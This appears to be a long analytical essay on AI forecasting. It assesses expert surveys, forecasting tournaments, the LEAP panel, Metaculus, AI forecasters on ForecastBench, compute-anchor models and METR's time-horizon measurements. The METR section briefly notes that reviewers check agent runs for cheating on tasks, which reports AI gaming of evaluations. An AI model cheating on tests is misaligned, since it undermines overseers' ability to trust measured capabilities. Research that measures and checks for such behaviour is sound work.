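Some of the narrower forecasts can already be checked, unlike the HLMI dates. In early 2023, Levermore judged that 10 of the 32 milestones from the 2016 survey had happened, with a plausible range of 7 to 15. He estimated that the experts had expected about 9. He then calculated a Brier score from their median answers and compared it with the scores they would have received if they had predicted longer or shorter times for every milestone.

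| Version of the 2016 forecasts | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| As given | 0.21 |
| Every wait 1.2 times as long | 0.25 |
| Every wait 1.5 times as long | 0.27 |
| Every wait divided by 1.2 | 0.24 |
| Every wait divided by 1.5 | 0.29 |
| Forecasts shuffled among the milestones | 0.31 |

The experts scored better than any of the altered versions, so they seem to have had the overall pace about right. It is less clear that they knew which milestones would come first. A forecaster who expected about 10 of the 32 milestones to happen, and so gave each one a 31% chance, would also have scored 0.21. Even a rough guess would have been enough, since any single figure from 25 to 40% would have scored 0.22 or better. Levermore thinks his rounding made the experts' score 5 to 10% worse. If so, their true score would be 0.19 or 0.20, slightly better than that forecaster's.

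The shuffled version suggests that the experts had some knowledge of the order, though Levermore shuffled the forecasts only once. By his scoring, AI progress was faster than the experts expected in writing text and code, and slower in robotics and playing games.

### Milestones that had already happened

Alexander scored the same 32 milestones and was at first even more impressed by the forecasts. By his count, the experts had predicted six milestones too early and six too late. They had predicted that AI would be able to write a good high-school history essay in 2023, and he judged that it could do so that year. Levermore had scored that milestone as not yet met, so the experts' measured accuracy depends partly on who does the scoring.

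Alexander later changed his mind after looking at the 2022 survey, in which a mostly new group of researchers made predictions about the same milestones. Nine of the milestones had already happened by the time of the survey or happened within months of it, and the researchers had predicted later dates for all nine.

| Milestone | When AI met it, according to Alexander | 2016 forecast | 2022 forecast |
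|---|---|---|---|
| Play well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2019 | 2027 |
| Sort unfamiliar objects into classes | 2021 | 2020 or 2021 | 2025 |
| Write Python code for simple algorithms | 2021 | 2026 | 2025 |
| Learn to sort much longer lists than those in training | 2022 | 2021 | 2027 |
| Answer easily searched factual questions better than an expert | 2022 | 2021 | 2026 or 2027 |
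| Do the same for open-ended factual questions | 2022 | 2026 | 2027 |
| Answer questions that have no definite answer well | 2022 | 2026 | 2032 |
| Explain its moves in a computer game | 2022 | 2026 | 2031 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2023 | 2025 |

AI had met the first three before the 2022 survey began. Some respondents may have assumed that they could not answer "already" to a question about the future, although a few did answer zero. That assumption does not explain the forecasts for the five milestones that Alexander's judges credited to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released about four months after the survey closed. Researchers had expected these to take between four and ten years. The survey counted a task as feasible if a leading lab could achieve it within a year, so by that definition all five were already feasible during the survey.

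For eight of the nine milestones, the researchers had given less than a 10% chance that AI would meet them so early. Some may have had a stricter standard in mind than Alexander's judges did, but that would have to explain all eight cases. The researchers also ranked the tasks poorly. Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order they predicted and the order in which AI met the milestones. In both rounds they expected the video game Angry Birds to be among the first milestones AI would meet, but AI still had not beaten the best human players when Alexander wrote.

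He suspects that people choose a wait that sounds right for a difficult problem and would choose much the same wait in any year. If so, their predicted dates would have moved six years later between 2016 and 2022, while dates based on a fixed view of the future would not have moved at all. The median milestone moved three years later, about halfway between. On this account the 2016 group did well partly by luck, because waits that sounded reasonable happened to be about right that year.

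### An unsolved problem in mathematics

The surveys include one much harder task, solving a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. In the 2024 round, the median date by which respondents gave AI a 50% chance of doing this was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems with an unreleased model. The problem is whether solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, always stay smooth or can break down.

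The proof had still not been formally validated in October, and the prize rules require publication and at least two years of scrutiny, so an official decision is not close. If the proof holds, AI reached the milestone 28 years before the median date, and the milestone was feasible, as the survey defines it, less than a year after researchers answered. The forecast remains open if mathematicians find a fatal error.

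Even that would not prove that every respondent had forecast badly. A median date of 2054 is compatible with some probability of arrival in the 2020s, and experts disagreed widely. Sarma and colleagues report that in a 2025 round of the LEAP panel, a quarter of experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30%.

AI experts have also underestimated progress in more recent forecasts, as they did with the 2022 milestones. Todd compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress to October 2026 and found that AI experts had expected too little, though their forecasts were better than those of superforecasters and the public. This does not justify moving the HLMI date earlier by the same amount, because progress has beaten forecasts mostly in language, code and mathematics. HLMI also requires tasks that need a robot, and in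 2023 Levermore found that robotics was behind the experts' schedule.

### Whether present methods are enough

For a 2025 report on the future of AI research, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, asked researchers whether scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. Of 475 respondents, 76% thought this was unlikely or very unlikely, which is close to Yann LeCun's position. They could still expect AGI soon, since someone may invent a better approach.

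In its October 2026 online poll of 103 researchers, the news site Cybernews asked about both methods and dates. Playtech reports that 52.4% thought AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% thought current methods were enough and 26.2% thought they might be. On timing, 22.3% said AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. These three groups total 68 people, or 66%. Since 54 people thought a breakthrough was necessary, at least 19 must have held that view while also saying that AGI already existed or would arrive within five years. Most of them presumably expected the breakthrough within that time.

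The poll's dates are much earlier than those in the AI Impacts surveys, partly because its definition of AGI is less demanding. The system has to do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. It doesn't have to be cheaper than a person, do every task or do any physical work. The poll also came almost two years after the latest AI Impacts round, so nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from the definition and how much from a change of opinion.

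The poll is also too small to be strong evidence. Even if the 103 people were a random sample, the true share who think AGI exists could be anywhere from about 14% to 30%. Anyone who had contributed to an AI paper, even an unreviewed preprint, could qualify, whereas AI Impacts requires publication at a leading venue. Some respondents may not have applied the definition carefully. If AGI already exists, current methods must be enough to build it, yet 23 people said it exists and only 20 said current methods are enough.

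## Forecasting panels, tournaments and question platforms

AI Impacts pays researchers to take its survey regardless of how accurate their forecasts are. The organisers of tournaments, standing panels and forecasting websites specify in advance how each question will be resolved, ask forecasters to revise their answers, reward accuracy and publish scores. But they attract far fewer researchers than AI Impacts does, and many of their forecasters are people who enjoy forecasting.

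The rules for resolving forecasting questions can be strict. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The question stayed open because Anthropic had already released both models.

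### Rewarding forecasts that nobody can check

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 people, about half of them superforecasters and half specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They answered 172 questions about 2024, 2030, 2050 and 2100.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, a 2023 report that uses the tournament's results, explains that participants first forecast alone, then joined online teams made up entirely of superforecasters or entirely of specialists. Each superforecaster team later merged with a specialist team for a second round of debate. After both rounds, everyone submitted forecasts again. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

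The organisers could pay for accuracy on the 2024 questions, but forecasters won't live to collect a prize for accuracy about 2100. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose earlier tournaments identified the first superforecasters, proposed *reciprocal scoring* for such questions in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022). It pays forecasters more the better they predict what other capable forecasters will say. If those others are studying the same evidence and trying to get it right, a forecaster's best guess at their answer should be close to her best guess at the truth. The organisers applied the idea by paying bonuses to participants who both predicted others' forecasts well and wrote explanations that persuaded them.

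The experimental support is encouraging but narrow. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) reviews a study that randomly assigned people to simply give their opinions, earn money for being right, or earn money for matching the forecasts of a separate group of superforecasters. People paid for matching the superforecasters were significantly more accurate than those who just gave their opinions, and slightly but not significantly less accurate than those paid for being right. But the superforecasters had a proven record on that kind of question, which no one has for forecasts of AI fifty years ahead.

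Reciprocal scoring also gives the wrong incentive to anyone who knows something the others don't. Suppose a specialist thinks AGI has a 40% chance of arriving by 2035 and expects the other participants to say 10%. Reciprocal scoring pays her for predicting their answer, so she has an incentive to write 10%. She can still try to persuade them, which is why the organisers also rewarded explanations.

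*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side persuaded the other to change its views materially in four months. Some participants blamed the format. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one recalls waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. Another commenter points out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed were probably not typical of their fields. About 42% of the expert group had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement long concerned about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

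### What happened to the tournament's forecasts

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group assigned to each of four AI results that later happened. MATH is a set of competition mathematics problems, MMLU is a large multiple-choice exam, and QuALITY is a test of reading long passages. The Brier scores are calculated here from those probabilities.

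| Result | Superforecasters | Brier score | Domain experts | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 0.82 | 21.4% | 0.62 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 0.86 | 25% | 0.56 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 0.64 | 43.5% | 0.32 |
| Gold-level result at the mathematics olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 0.95 | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| Average | 9.7% | 0.82 | 24.6% | 0.58 |

On the olympiad question, the superforecasters' 2.3% forecast has a Brier score of (0.023 − 1)² ≈ 0.955, and the experts' 8.6% forecast has a score of (0.086 − 1)² ≈ 0.835 (lower is better). A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. The experts' forecast was almost the same as the 8% that Paul Christiano gave in his bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, so his scepticism was ordinary for the time.

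The superforecasters' four misses in the same direction count less against them than four unrelated misses would. Language models got better at reasoning in general, which raised all four scores together, so the misses may all come from one large mistake about language models.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance. The experts lost their lead partly because of their forecasts on climate technology. They expected machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air to remove 0.60 million tonnes in 2024, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million. The experts' forecasts of the cost of green hydrogen were also less accurate than the superforecasters'. Specialists in both fields expected faster progress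 than superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Some of the AI experts' advantage may therefore have come from optimism about technology, not from knowing more about AI.

Individual forecasters did no better than a formula that assumed nothing would change, or one that continued the existing trend. Many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such formulas. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual forecaster. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change formula, but it did not beat the trend formula.

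The organisers had also hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose long-run forecasts to trust. Experts were far more worried than superforecasters about the risks from AI by 2100, but participants' short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of the risks by that date. One reason may be that people who disagreed about AI's long-run dangers largely agreed about 45 shorter-run indicators, so what happened in 2024 could do little to show who was right about 2100.

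The next batch of questions resolves in 2030 and should separate the two groups better. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, so the outcome depends on one man's judgement. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. Both groups will score below 0.01 if he hasn't, but if he has, the superforecasters will score 0.98 and the experts 0.83.

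### A panel that answers every month

The tournament ended after one summer, but LEAP, the institute's standing panel, started in June 2025 and is due to run for three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the white paper that introduced it, describes monthly surveys meant to map the full range of views about AI among experts and the public. At launch the panel had more than 300 experts, made up of 119 in AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 from industry and 68 economists. They forecast alongside 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Twenty of the industry experts worked at one of five leading AI companies, so LEAP includes some of the people AI Impacts has trouble reaching.

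In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from the previous summer about how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale of technologies where electricity is level 8 and agriculture is level 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Because these averages cover the same people, the increases reflect changed opinions, whereas in repeated surveys of different people a shift of that size could come from a change in who replied.

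In the same wave, the panel forecast when AGI would arrive, using a demanding definition that covers every desk occupation but no physical work. Assuming that AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert gave a 25% chance by 2039, a 50% chance by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. Without that assumption, the chance by 2039 is about 20%. The superforecasters' median was slightly earlier, at 2047, even though they had been the sceptics on AI in the 2022 tournament. They also expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did.

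The panel's next survey, Wave 10, ran from 16 June to 7 July 2026 and asked about benefits such as health and wealth, not about the date of AGI. The 2050 median therefore reflects the panel's opinion in April and May, before METR's November report on Anthropic and the revisions that followed it.

Wave 10 shows that the panel expects even very capable AI to change the economy slowly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports forecasts that assume rapid progress by 2030, with AI matching or surpassing the best people at both mental and physical work. On that assumption, the median expert expects advanced economies to grow by only 5% in 2050, compared with about 2% a year over the past two decades, and gives a one in ten chance of growth of 10% or more. People disagree about whether these numbers are too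 low for a world of fully autonomous machines. Many panelists seem to think that law, habit and shortages of things other than AI would hold the economy back. Others might reply that panelists gave the scenario too little thought.

### Forecasts that AI overtook

The panel has done badly on near-term questions about coding and mathematics. In late 2025 it forecast the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, and the institute concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress.

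That miss was large, but a commenter on the institute's post explains that the test had only 15 problems, so a score of 33% means five correct answers. Before GPT-5.2, the best models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three. The new model therefore added two to the number AI systems had collectively solved. Each problem was worth almost seven percentage points, so a forecaster could be far off on the score while having a fair idea of how fast the field was moving.

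The forecasts about FrontierMath, a much larger set of research-level mathematics problems, are harder to excuse. Only 23% of LEAP's experts expected AI to saturate it by the end of 2030. By September 2026, according to Todd, the best score was 94%. Superforecasters also expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have annualised revenue of $90 billion at the end of 2026, and the companies passed that figure by July. Revenue is a useful check because it depends on customers, and developers can't inflate it by training a model on the answers to a test.

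These misses suggest that LEAP's AGI date may be too late, but most of them were in mathematics and programming, so they can't be used to estimate by how much.

### Asking panelists about each other

LEAP has its own panelists decide questions that no test can settle. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s ... (2025)*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduces the question that caused the most confusion. It asked what percentage of panelists would say that slow, moderate or rapid progress best matched the state of AI at the end of 2030. The average expert predicted that 23% would choose rapid progress and 28% slow, but readers mistook the answers for the probabilities of the scenarios themselves.

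Panelists with different beliefs can give the same answer to that question. One might be certain that exactly 23% of her colleagues will choose rapid progress, about 49% moderate and 28% slow, so she gives rapid progress no chance of winning the vote. Another might think there is a 23% chance that everybody will choose rapid progress and a 77% chance that nobody will. The share he expects on average is also 23%, but he gives rapid progress a 23% chance of winning. Readers can't tell these beliefs apart from the published average. The word "match" is a further problem, because the rapid scenario includes AI that writes prize-worthy novels and finds new cures for cancer, and a panelist could choose it as the closest description even if half of that had not happened.

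The panel's later AGI question is better framed because forecasters estimate the probability of a definite event, a majority vote that AGI exists. They still have to predict their colleagues' standards, much as participants do under reciprocal scoring.

### Metaculus and its two dates

Metaculus is a website where anyone can forecast the answer to a question, change the forecast at any time and receive a score when the question resolves. The site combines users' forecasts into a running community forecast. It has two well-known questions about AGI, and journalists often quote the forecast date from one without saying which.

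In late July 2026, Metaculus's list of AGI questions showed a community forecast of August 2028 for "weakly general AI", the easier of two questions. To qualify, a single system must pass a conversational Turing test, resolve ambiguous sentences, do well on the mathematics section of a college entrance exam and learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from limited play. The forecast for the harder question, the "first general AI system", was October 2032. That system must pass a two-hour Turing test with hostile judges, answer exam questions in many subjects, write working programs and control a robot that can assemble a complicated model car.

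At the end of 2024, the forecast date for the harder question was about 2031. It had moved about a year later even as AI scores on difficult mathematics and programming tests rose sharply. Language models had already come close to meeting the question's exam and programming conditions, so better scores on similar tests hardly bring the date forward. The model car and the two-hour interview remain, and each year without a robot that can assemble the car is a reason to move the date later. Someone also has to run all the tests on a single system. AI companies have little reason to arrange a formal Turing test or teach their best model a game from 1984, so the question can stay open after a capable enough system exists.

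LEAP's superforecasters give a date about fifteen years later than forecasters on the harder Metaculus question do, although LEAP's definition doesn't require a robot. The main reason is probably that LEAP requires AI to beat nine in ten professionals in every desk occupation. A system could meet Metaculus's four conditions and still be unable to replace a bakery's bookkeeper. The forecasters also differ, since anyone interested in AGI can answer on Metaculus.

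### Todd's scorecard

Todd, a LEAP panelist, compared predictions, including his own and those of company leaders, with 18 months of AI progress. He ranks the company leaders as most accurate, though slightly too optimistic. He found that the AI experts, superforecasters and public all expected too little progress.

He judges his own forecasts fairly harshly. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it had already reached 40% by the end of 2025. He forecast 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro for the end of 2026 and gives the actual score at the end of 2025 as 53%, which is higher than the institute's 33% and may come from a different set of problems. He gave AI a 7% chance of solving a leading unsolved mathematics problem by December 2027. His forecast of a six-hour METR time horizon, twice what most people expected, looked on track. He might have been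 too optimistic only about the leading companies' revenue, for which his median forecast was $225 billion by the end of 2026. Of his formal forecasts, three were within the ranges he had given and two predicted much slower progress than occurred.

He blames two habits. In early 2025, nobody could be sure whether the faster progress that had begun in 2024 would last, so he often forecast a pace between the old trend and the new one. He also read test scores on the wrong scale. On many tests, scores rise along an S-shaped curve, and near the bottom a steady rate of improvement multiplies them. A step that takes a model from 2% to 4% should therefore take a model at 10% to about 20%, not 12%. A forecaster who adds the same two points every year will fall further behind each year until the curve flattens near the top.

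The choice of questions seriously weakens the comparison. Todd picked most of them himself or answered them as a panelist, and they lean towards mathematics, coding and revenue, where AI did best. He does include one question that forecasters who expected slow progress got right, which is whether AI would have had a large effect on GDP or employment by now. Company leaders' forecasts are also much less precise than LEAP's, and Todd's rule of reading their "six months" as six to eighteen months is generous to them, since he arrived at it after seeing the results.

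Eighteen months is also a short time over which to rank forecasters. Progress was fast throughout, so any group that tended to predict fast progress would have scored well, whether from knowledge or from habit. Elon Musk has predicted rapid progress in both driverless cars and AI for a decade. A ranking of driverless car forecasts for 2016 to 2020 would have put him near the bottom and Rodney Brooks, who expected slower progress, near the top.

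### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now compete in the same forecasting tournaments as people. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, gives both groups questions about the near future and scores their forecasts once the answers are known. Some of the questions come from data series such as share prices and interest rates, and the rest from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In July 2026 the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems' scores were statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters. The best system came from the start-up Cassi AI, whose software breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models.

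"Statistically indistinguishable" means that the data are consistent with equal accuracy but don't prove it. The comparison also relies on extrapolation, because superforecasters last answered ForecastBench questions in 2024 and the institute has to estimate how they would do on today's questions. It admits that this method becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with human forecasters for autumn 2026.

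Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected strongly in *Not So Fast* (2026), complaining that the superforecasters in the 2024 round worked largely alone and rarely updated, although superforecasters do better in teams. The company has an obvious interest in the answer, but its point is reasonable. *Not So Fast* also raises the problem of models copying market prices. ForecastBench shows forecasters the current market price on its market questions, and the forecasts of one earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices, so the model was doing little more than repeating them.

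In August, Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, compared every forecaster with enough resolved market questions against the market price that forecaster had seen. Of these, 442 scored worse than the price. None reliably beat it after allowing for the number of tests, including the two that came closest, Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median. Parity between AI systems and superforecasters on these questions may therefore mean only that both have reached the level of a good market, which a program could also reach by copying the price.

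Results from live competitions are mixed. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professional forecasters beat bots in all four of Metaculus's quarterly contests from mid-2024 to mid-2025, and that their lead was larger at the end than at the start. It also casts doubt on claims of parity based on questions that have already resolved, because information about the answer can leak in. One system's developers claimed parity on ForecastBench as early as November 2025, in *AIA Forecaster* (2025). Bots had improved by summer 2026, when AI agents took five of the top ten places in that season's Metaculus Cup, including first, according to the newsletter Telling the Future (2026). Its author, who works with an AI forecasting company, calls these "exhibition results", not strict head-to-head contests. In July, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) estimated that the best professionals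 still had a small lead, which would disappear in about six months.

These results don't show that AI can forecast AI progress. A November 2026 post on Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, accepted that AI now equals top humans on ordinary forecasting questions and asked how far the skill carries over. In 2025, the institute's researchers had found AI systems significantly worse at conditional forecasts, such as how a policy would change the chance of some outcome, though they expected gradual improvement. AI forecasters also seem to underestimate AI progress, as humans do. In summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year at 5%. If OpenAI's proof holds up, that forecast will have a Brier score of 0.90, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

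Forecasters disagree about what went wrong. Some think it was a single piece of bad luck, since a 95% forecast should fail one time in twenty and AI abilities rise together, so one miss shows up in many places. Others blame the standard method, which starts from how often similar things happened in the past and adjusts a little. That works well for elections but badly for a field whose main input, computing power, has been growing exponentially. The second explanation fits the record better, because bad luck should not keep recurring after people have had a chance to correct for it. Forecasters underestimated AI in 2022, LEAP's panelists did so again in 2025 after seeing how the 2022 forecasts turned out, and the same thing seems to have happened in 2026.

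Telling a forecasting system to assume that AI will advance quickly doesn't solve the problem either. Researchers at the institute told Alexander that the system then raises its estimates on every AI question without working out what would follow from that assumption.

Long-range forecasts are the hardest to test. Astral Codex Ten mentions a single study of 25-year forecasts, all made by people. In principle, a developer could train a model only on data from before recent decades, ask it to forecast those decades, and score the answers immediately. It would be difficult to keep every hint of later events out of the training data, and even a few leaked facts could make a poor forecaster look very good.

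## Forecasts calculated from trends and models

Forecasting panels have often underestimated how fast AI abilities grow. A calculated forecast makes the growth rate explicit. The forecaster measures something that has grown steadily, estimates how much of it a fully autonomous AI would need, and calculates when the trend will reach that amount. Anyone who disagrees with one of the numbers can change it and see how far the date moves. The estimate of how much the AI would need is usually the weakest step, because nobody has seen such an AI yet.

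### Computing power and the brain

Hans Moravec reached his failed date of 2010 by estimating when computers would match the brain's processing power. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, wrote a much more careful version of the argument. She estimated when someone could afford enough computing power to train *transformative AI*, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

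Nobody knows how much training computation would be enough, so Cotra took several estimates from biology, which she called anchors. One is the computation a human brain performs in its first thirty years, about 10²⁴ operations at a rate of 10¹⁵ a second. Another is the computation that all nervous systems performed over the history of animal evolution, about 10⁴¹ operations. She gave most weight to anchors in between, for which she assumed an artificial network roughly as powerful as the brain and estimated how much training it would need.

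Suppose that, under one anchor, training would take 10³³ operations with 2025 methods, and the largest project that year can pay for 10²⁶. The shortfall is a factor of ten million, or about 23 doublings. Cotra expected spending on the largest projects to double about every two years, the price of computing to halve about every two and a half, and better algorithms to halve the number of operations needed every two to three. Together these trends would reduce the shortfall by about 1.3 doublings a year, so somebody could afford the training after 18 years, in 2043.

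Cotra's combined anchors gave a median of about 2050. In August 2022 she moved her median to about 2040 and raised her probability by 2036 from about 15% to 35%. One reason was that AI might only need to be able to automate AI research, because it could then develop the remaining capabilities.

The rate of algorithmic progress that Cotra assumed now looks much too slow. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language modelling had halved about every eight months. Using that rate moves the date in the example from 2043 to 2035.

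Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that brains and computers use computation so differently that nobody can infer what one needs from what the other uses. Moravec's failure supports his objection, and so does GPT-4. Epoch estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twenty times what a brain does in thirty years, yet GPT-4 could not do most jobs. Defenders reply that the method only has to give a rough range, and that evolution's total is a generous upper limit. But the two biological extremes differ by a factor of 10¹⁷, which takes 43 years to cover at 1.3 doublings a year, so the forecast date depends largely on how much weight a forecaster gives each anchor.

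In November 2026, Cotra wrote that some evidence from tests of AI systems "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year", according to Mother Jones.

### How METR measures a time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that an AI system completes at a given success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. METR pays specialists in programming, machine learning and security to do most of the tasks as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated. From the results, METR fits a curve for the probability that the agent completes a task that takes a person time t:

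P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, since P is one half when t equals h. The parameter k determines how fast the success rate falls as tasks get longer. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Those two horizons give a k of about 0.6.

The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI works, since agents usually finish several times faster than people. A 50% horizon also doesn't mean an even chance on every task of that length. GPT-5, which had a horizon of a little over two hours on METR's first set of tasks, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

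In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and recalculated how fast the horizon was doubling:

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days, which METR rounds to 7 months | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

In later estimates, the UK government's AI Security Institute put the doubling time of METR's 80% horizon at 4.2 months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives a doubling time of roughly four months. The choice of tasks affects the result. METR's doubling time since 2024 was 109 days with its old collection of tasks and 89 days with the new one.

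Part of the growth may also have been unusually easy. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A trend that includes this easy stretch could overestimate growth on longer tasks. But growth has been fast on longer tasks too. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives horizons of 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 and 12 hours for Opus 4.6 fourteen months later. That is a doubling every 3.4 months, or every 4.8 months if the true horizon for Opus 4.6 was 5 hours, the bottom of METR's confidence interval.

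The top of that interval was 66 hours. To find a model's limit, METR needs tasks that the model fails, but Opus 4.6 could solve some of the hardest ones. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's David Rein had already called the measurement "extremely noisy" when writing about the earlier results.

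On 20 November, METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new collection of tasks includes much longer and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially but that models are weaker where a task needs judgment. For instance, models asked to design new tests of AI produced none that METR's staff considered useful.

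### Extrapolating to a month of work

A full-time employee works about 167 hours a month. To reach tasks of that length, the horizon has to double 3.4 times from 16 hours, or 5.7 times from Mythos Preview's 80% horizon of 3.1 hours. The table counts from April 2026, when Anthropic announced the model.

| Doubling time | 50% success, from 16 hours | 80% success, from 3.1 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 months (early 2027) | 17 months (autumn 2027) |
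| 4 months | 14 months (mid-2027) | 23 months (spring 2028) |
| 7 months | 24 months (spring 2028) | 40 months (summer 2029) |

Requiring an 80% success rate instead of 50% delays the forecast date by nine months if the doubling time is four months, and by well over a year if it is seven. The 16-hour figure is the upper limit of METR's scale, so the true 50% horizon may have been longer, which would make the dates in the 50% column earlier.

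Neither success rate would be high enough for a bakery's payroll. A program with an 80% chance of completing each monthly payroll has only a 7% chance of getting through a year without a failure. The owner might want 99% reliability, but METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more very short tasks. If Opus 4.6's curve held at that level, its 99% horizon would be about 19 seconds, eleven doublings below its 50% horizon. At four months per doubling, the 99% horizon would reach any given task length almost four years after the 50% horizon did. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar rate, but it can't yet measure the 99% horizon to check.

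The starting point is also uncertain. Opus 4.6's interval of 5 to 66 hours spans 3.7 doublings, or 15 months at four months per doubling, which is more than the difference between the two columns in the middle row.

Forecasts that extrapolated the older trend soon looked too low. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a forecast with a median of 24 hours for the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year. It started from about 5 hours and allowed for somewhat faster growth than the long-run trend. About a month later, Opus 4.6 had already achieved half the doublings needed to reach 24 hours. Cotra later predicted horizons of over 100 hours by the end of 2026, according to the news site AI Productivity, but added that the concept of a time horizon "starts to break down" at such lengths. A person can split a month-long software project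 into many parts, and agents could do several at once, so the project need not count as a single 167-hour task.

### Test tasks and real work

In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus praised the care that had gone into METR's tasks but objected to measuring their difficulty by how long they take people. One task, writing software to match payments across currencies and time zones, took human experts an average of 23 hours and 37 minutes. A task that takes people a long time need not be hard for a machine, and a task that people do quickly may be. He also objected to giving an AI credit for a task length at which it fails half the time. METR's 80% horizon, the task length at which an AI succeeds 80% of the time, partly answers this objection because it has been growing at a similar rate to the 50% horizon. But it is much shorter, and most employers would want a success rate above 80%.

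Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR timed too few people, too many of them from its own circle. METR accepts much of the complaint about realism. A computer scores its tasks, mistakes seldom carry a penalty, and the agent doesn't have to deal with anyone else. METR also likens the human times to those of a new hire, who lacks an established employee's knowledge. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks.

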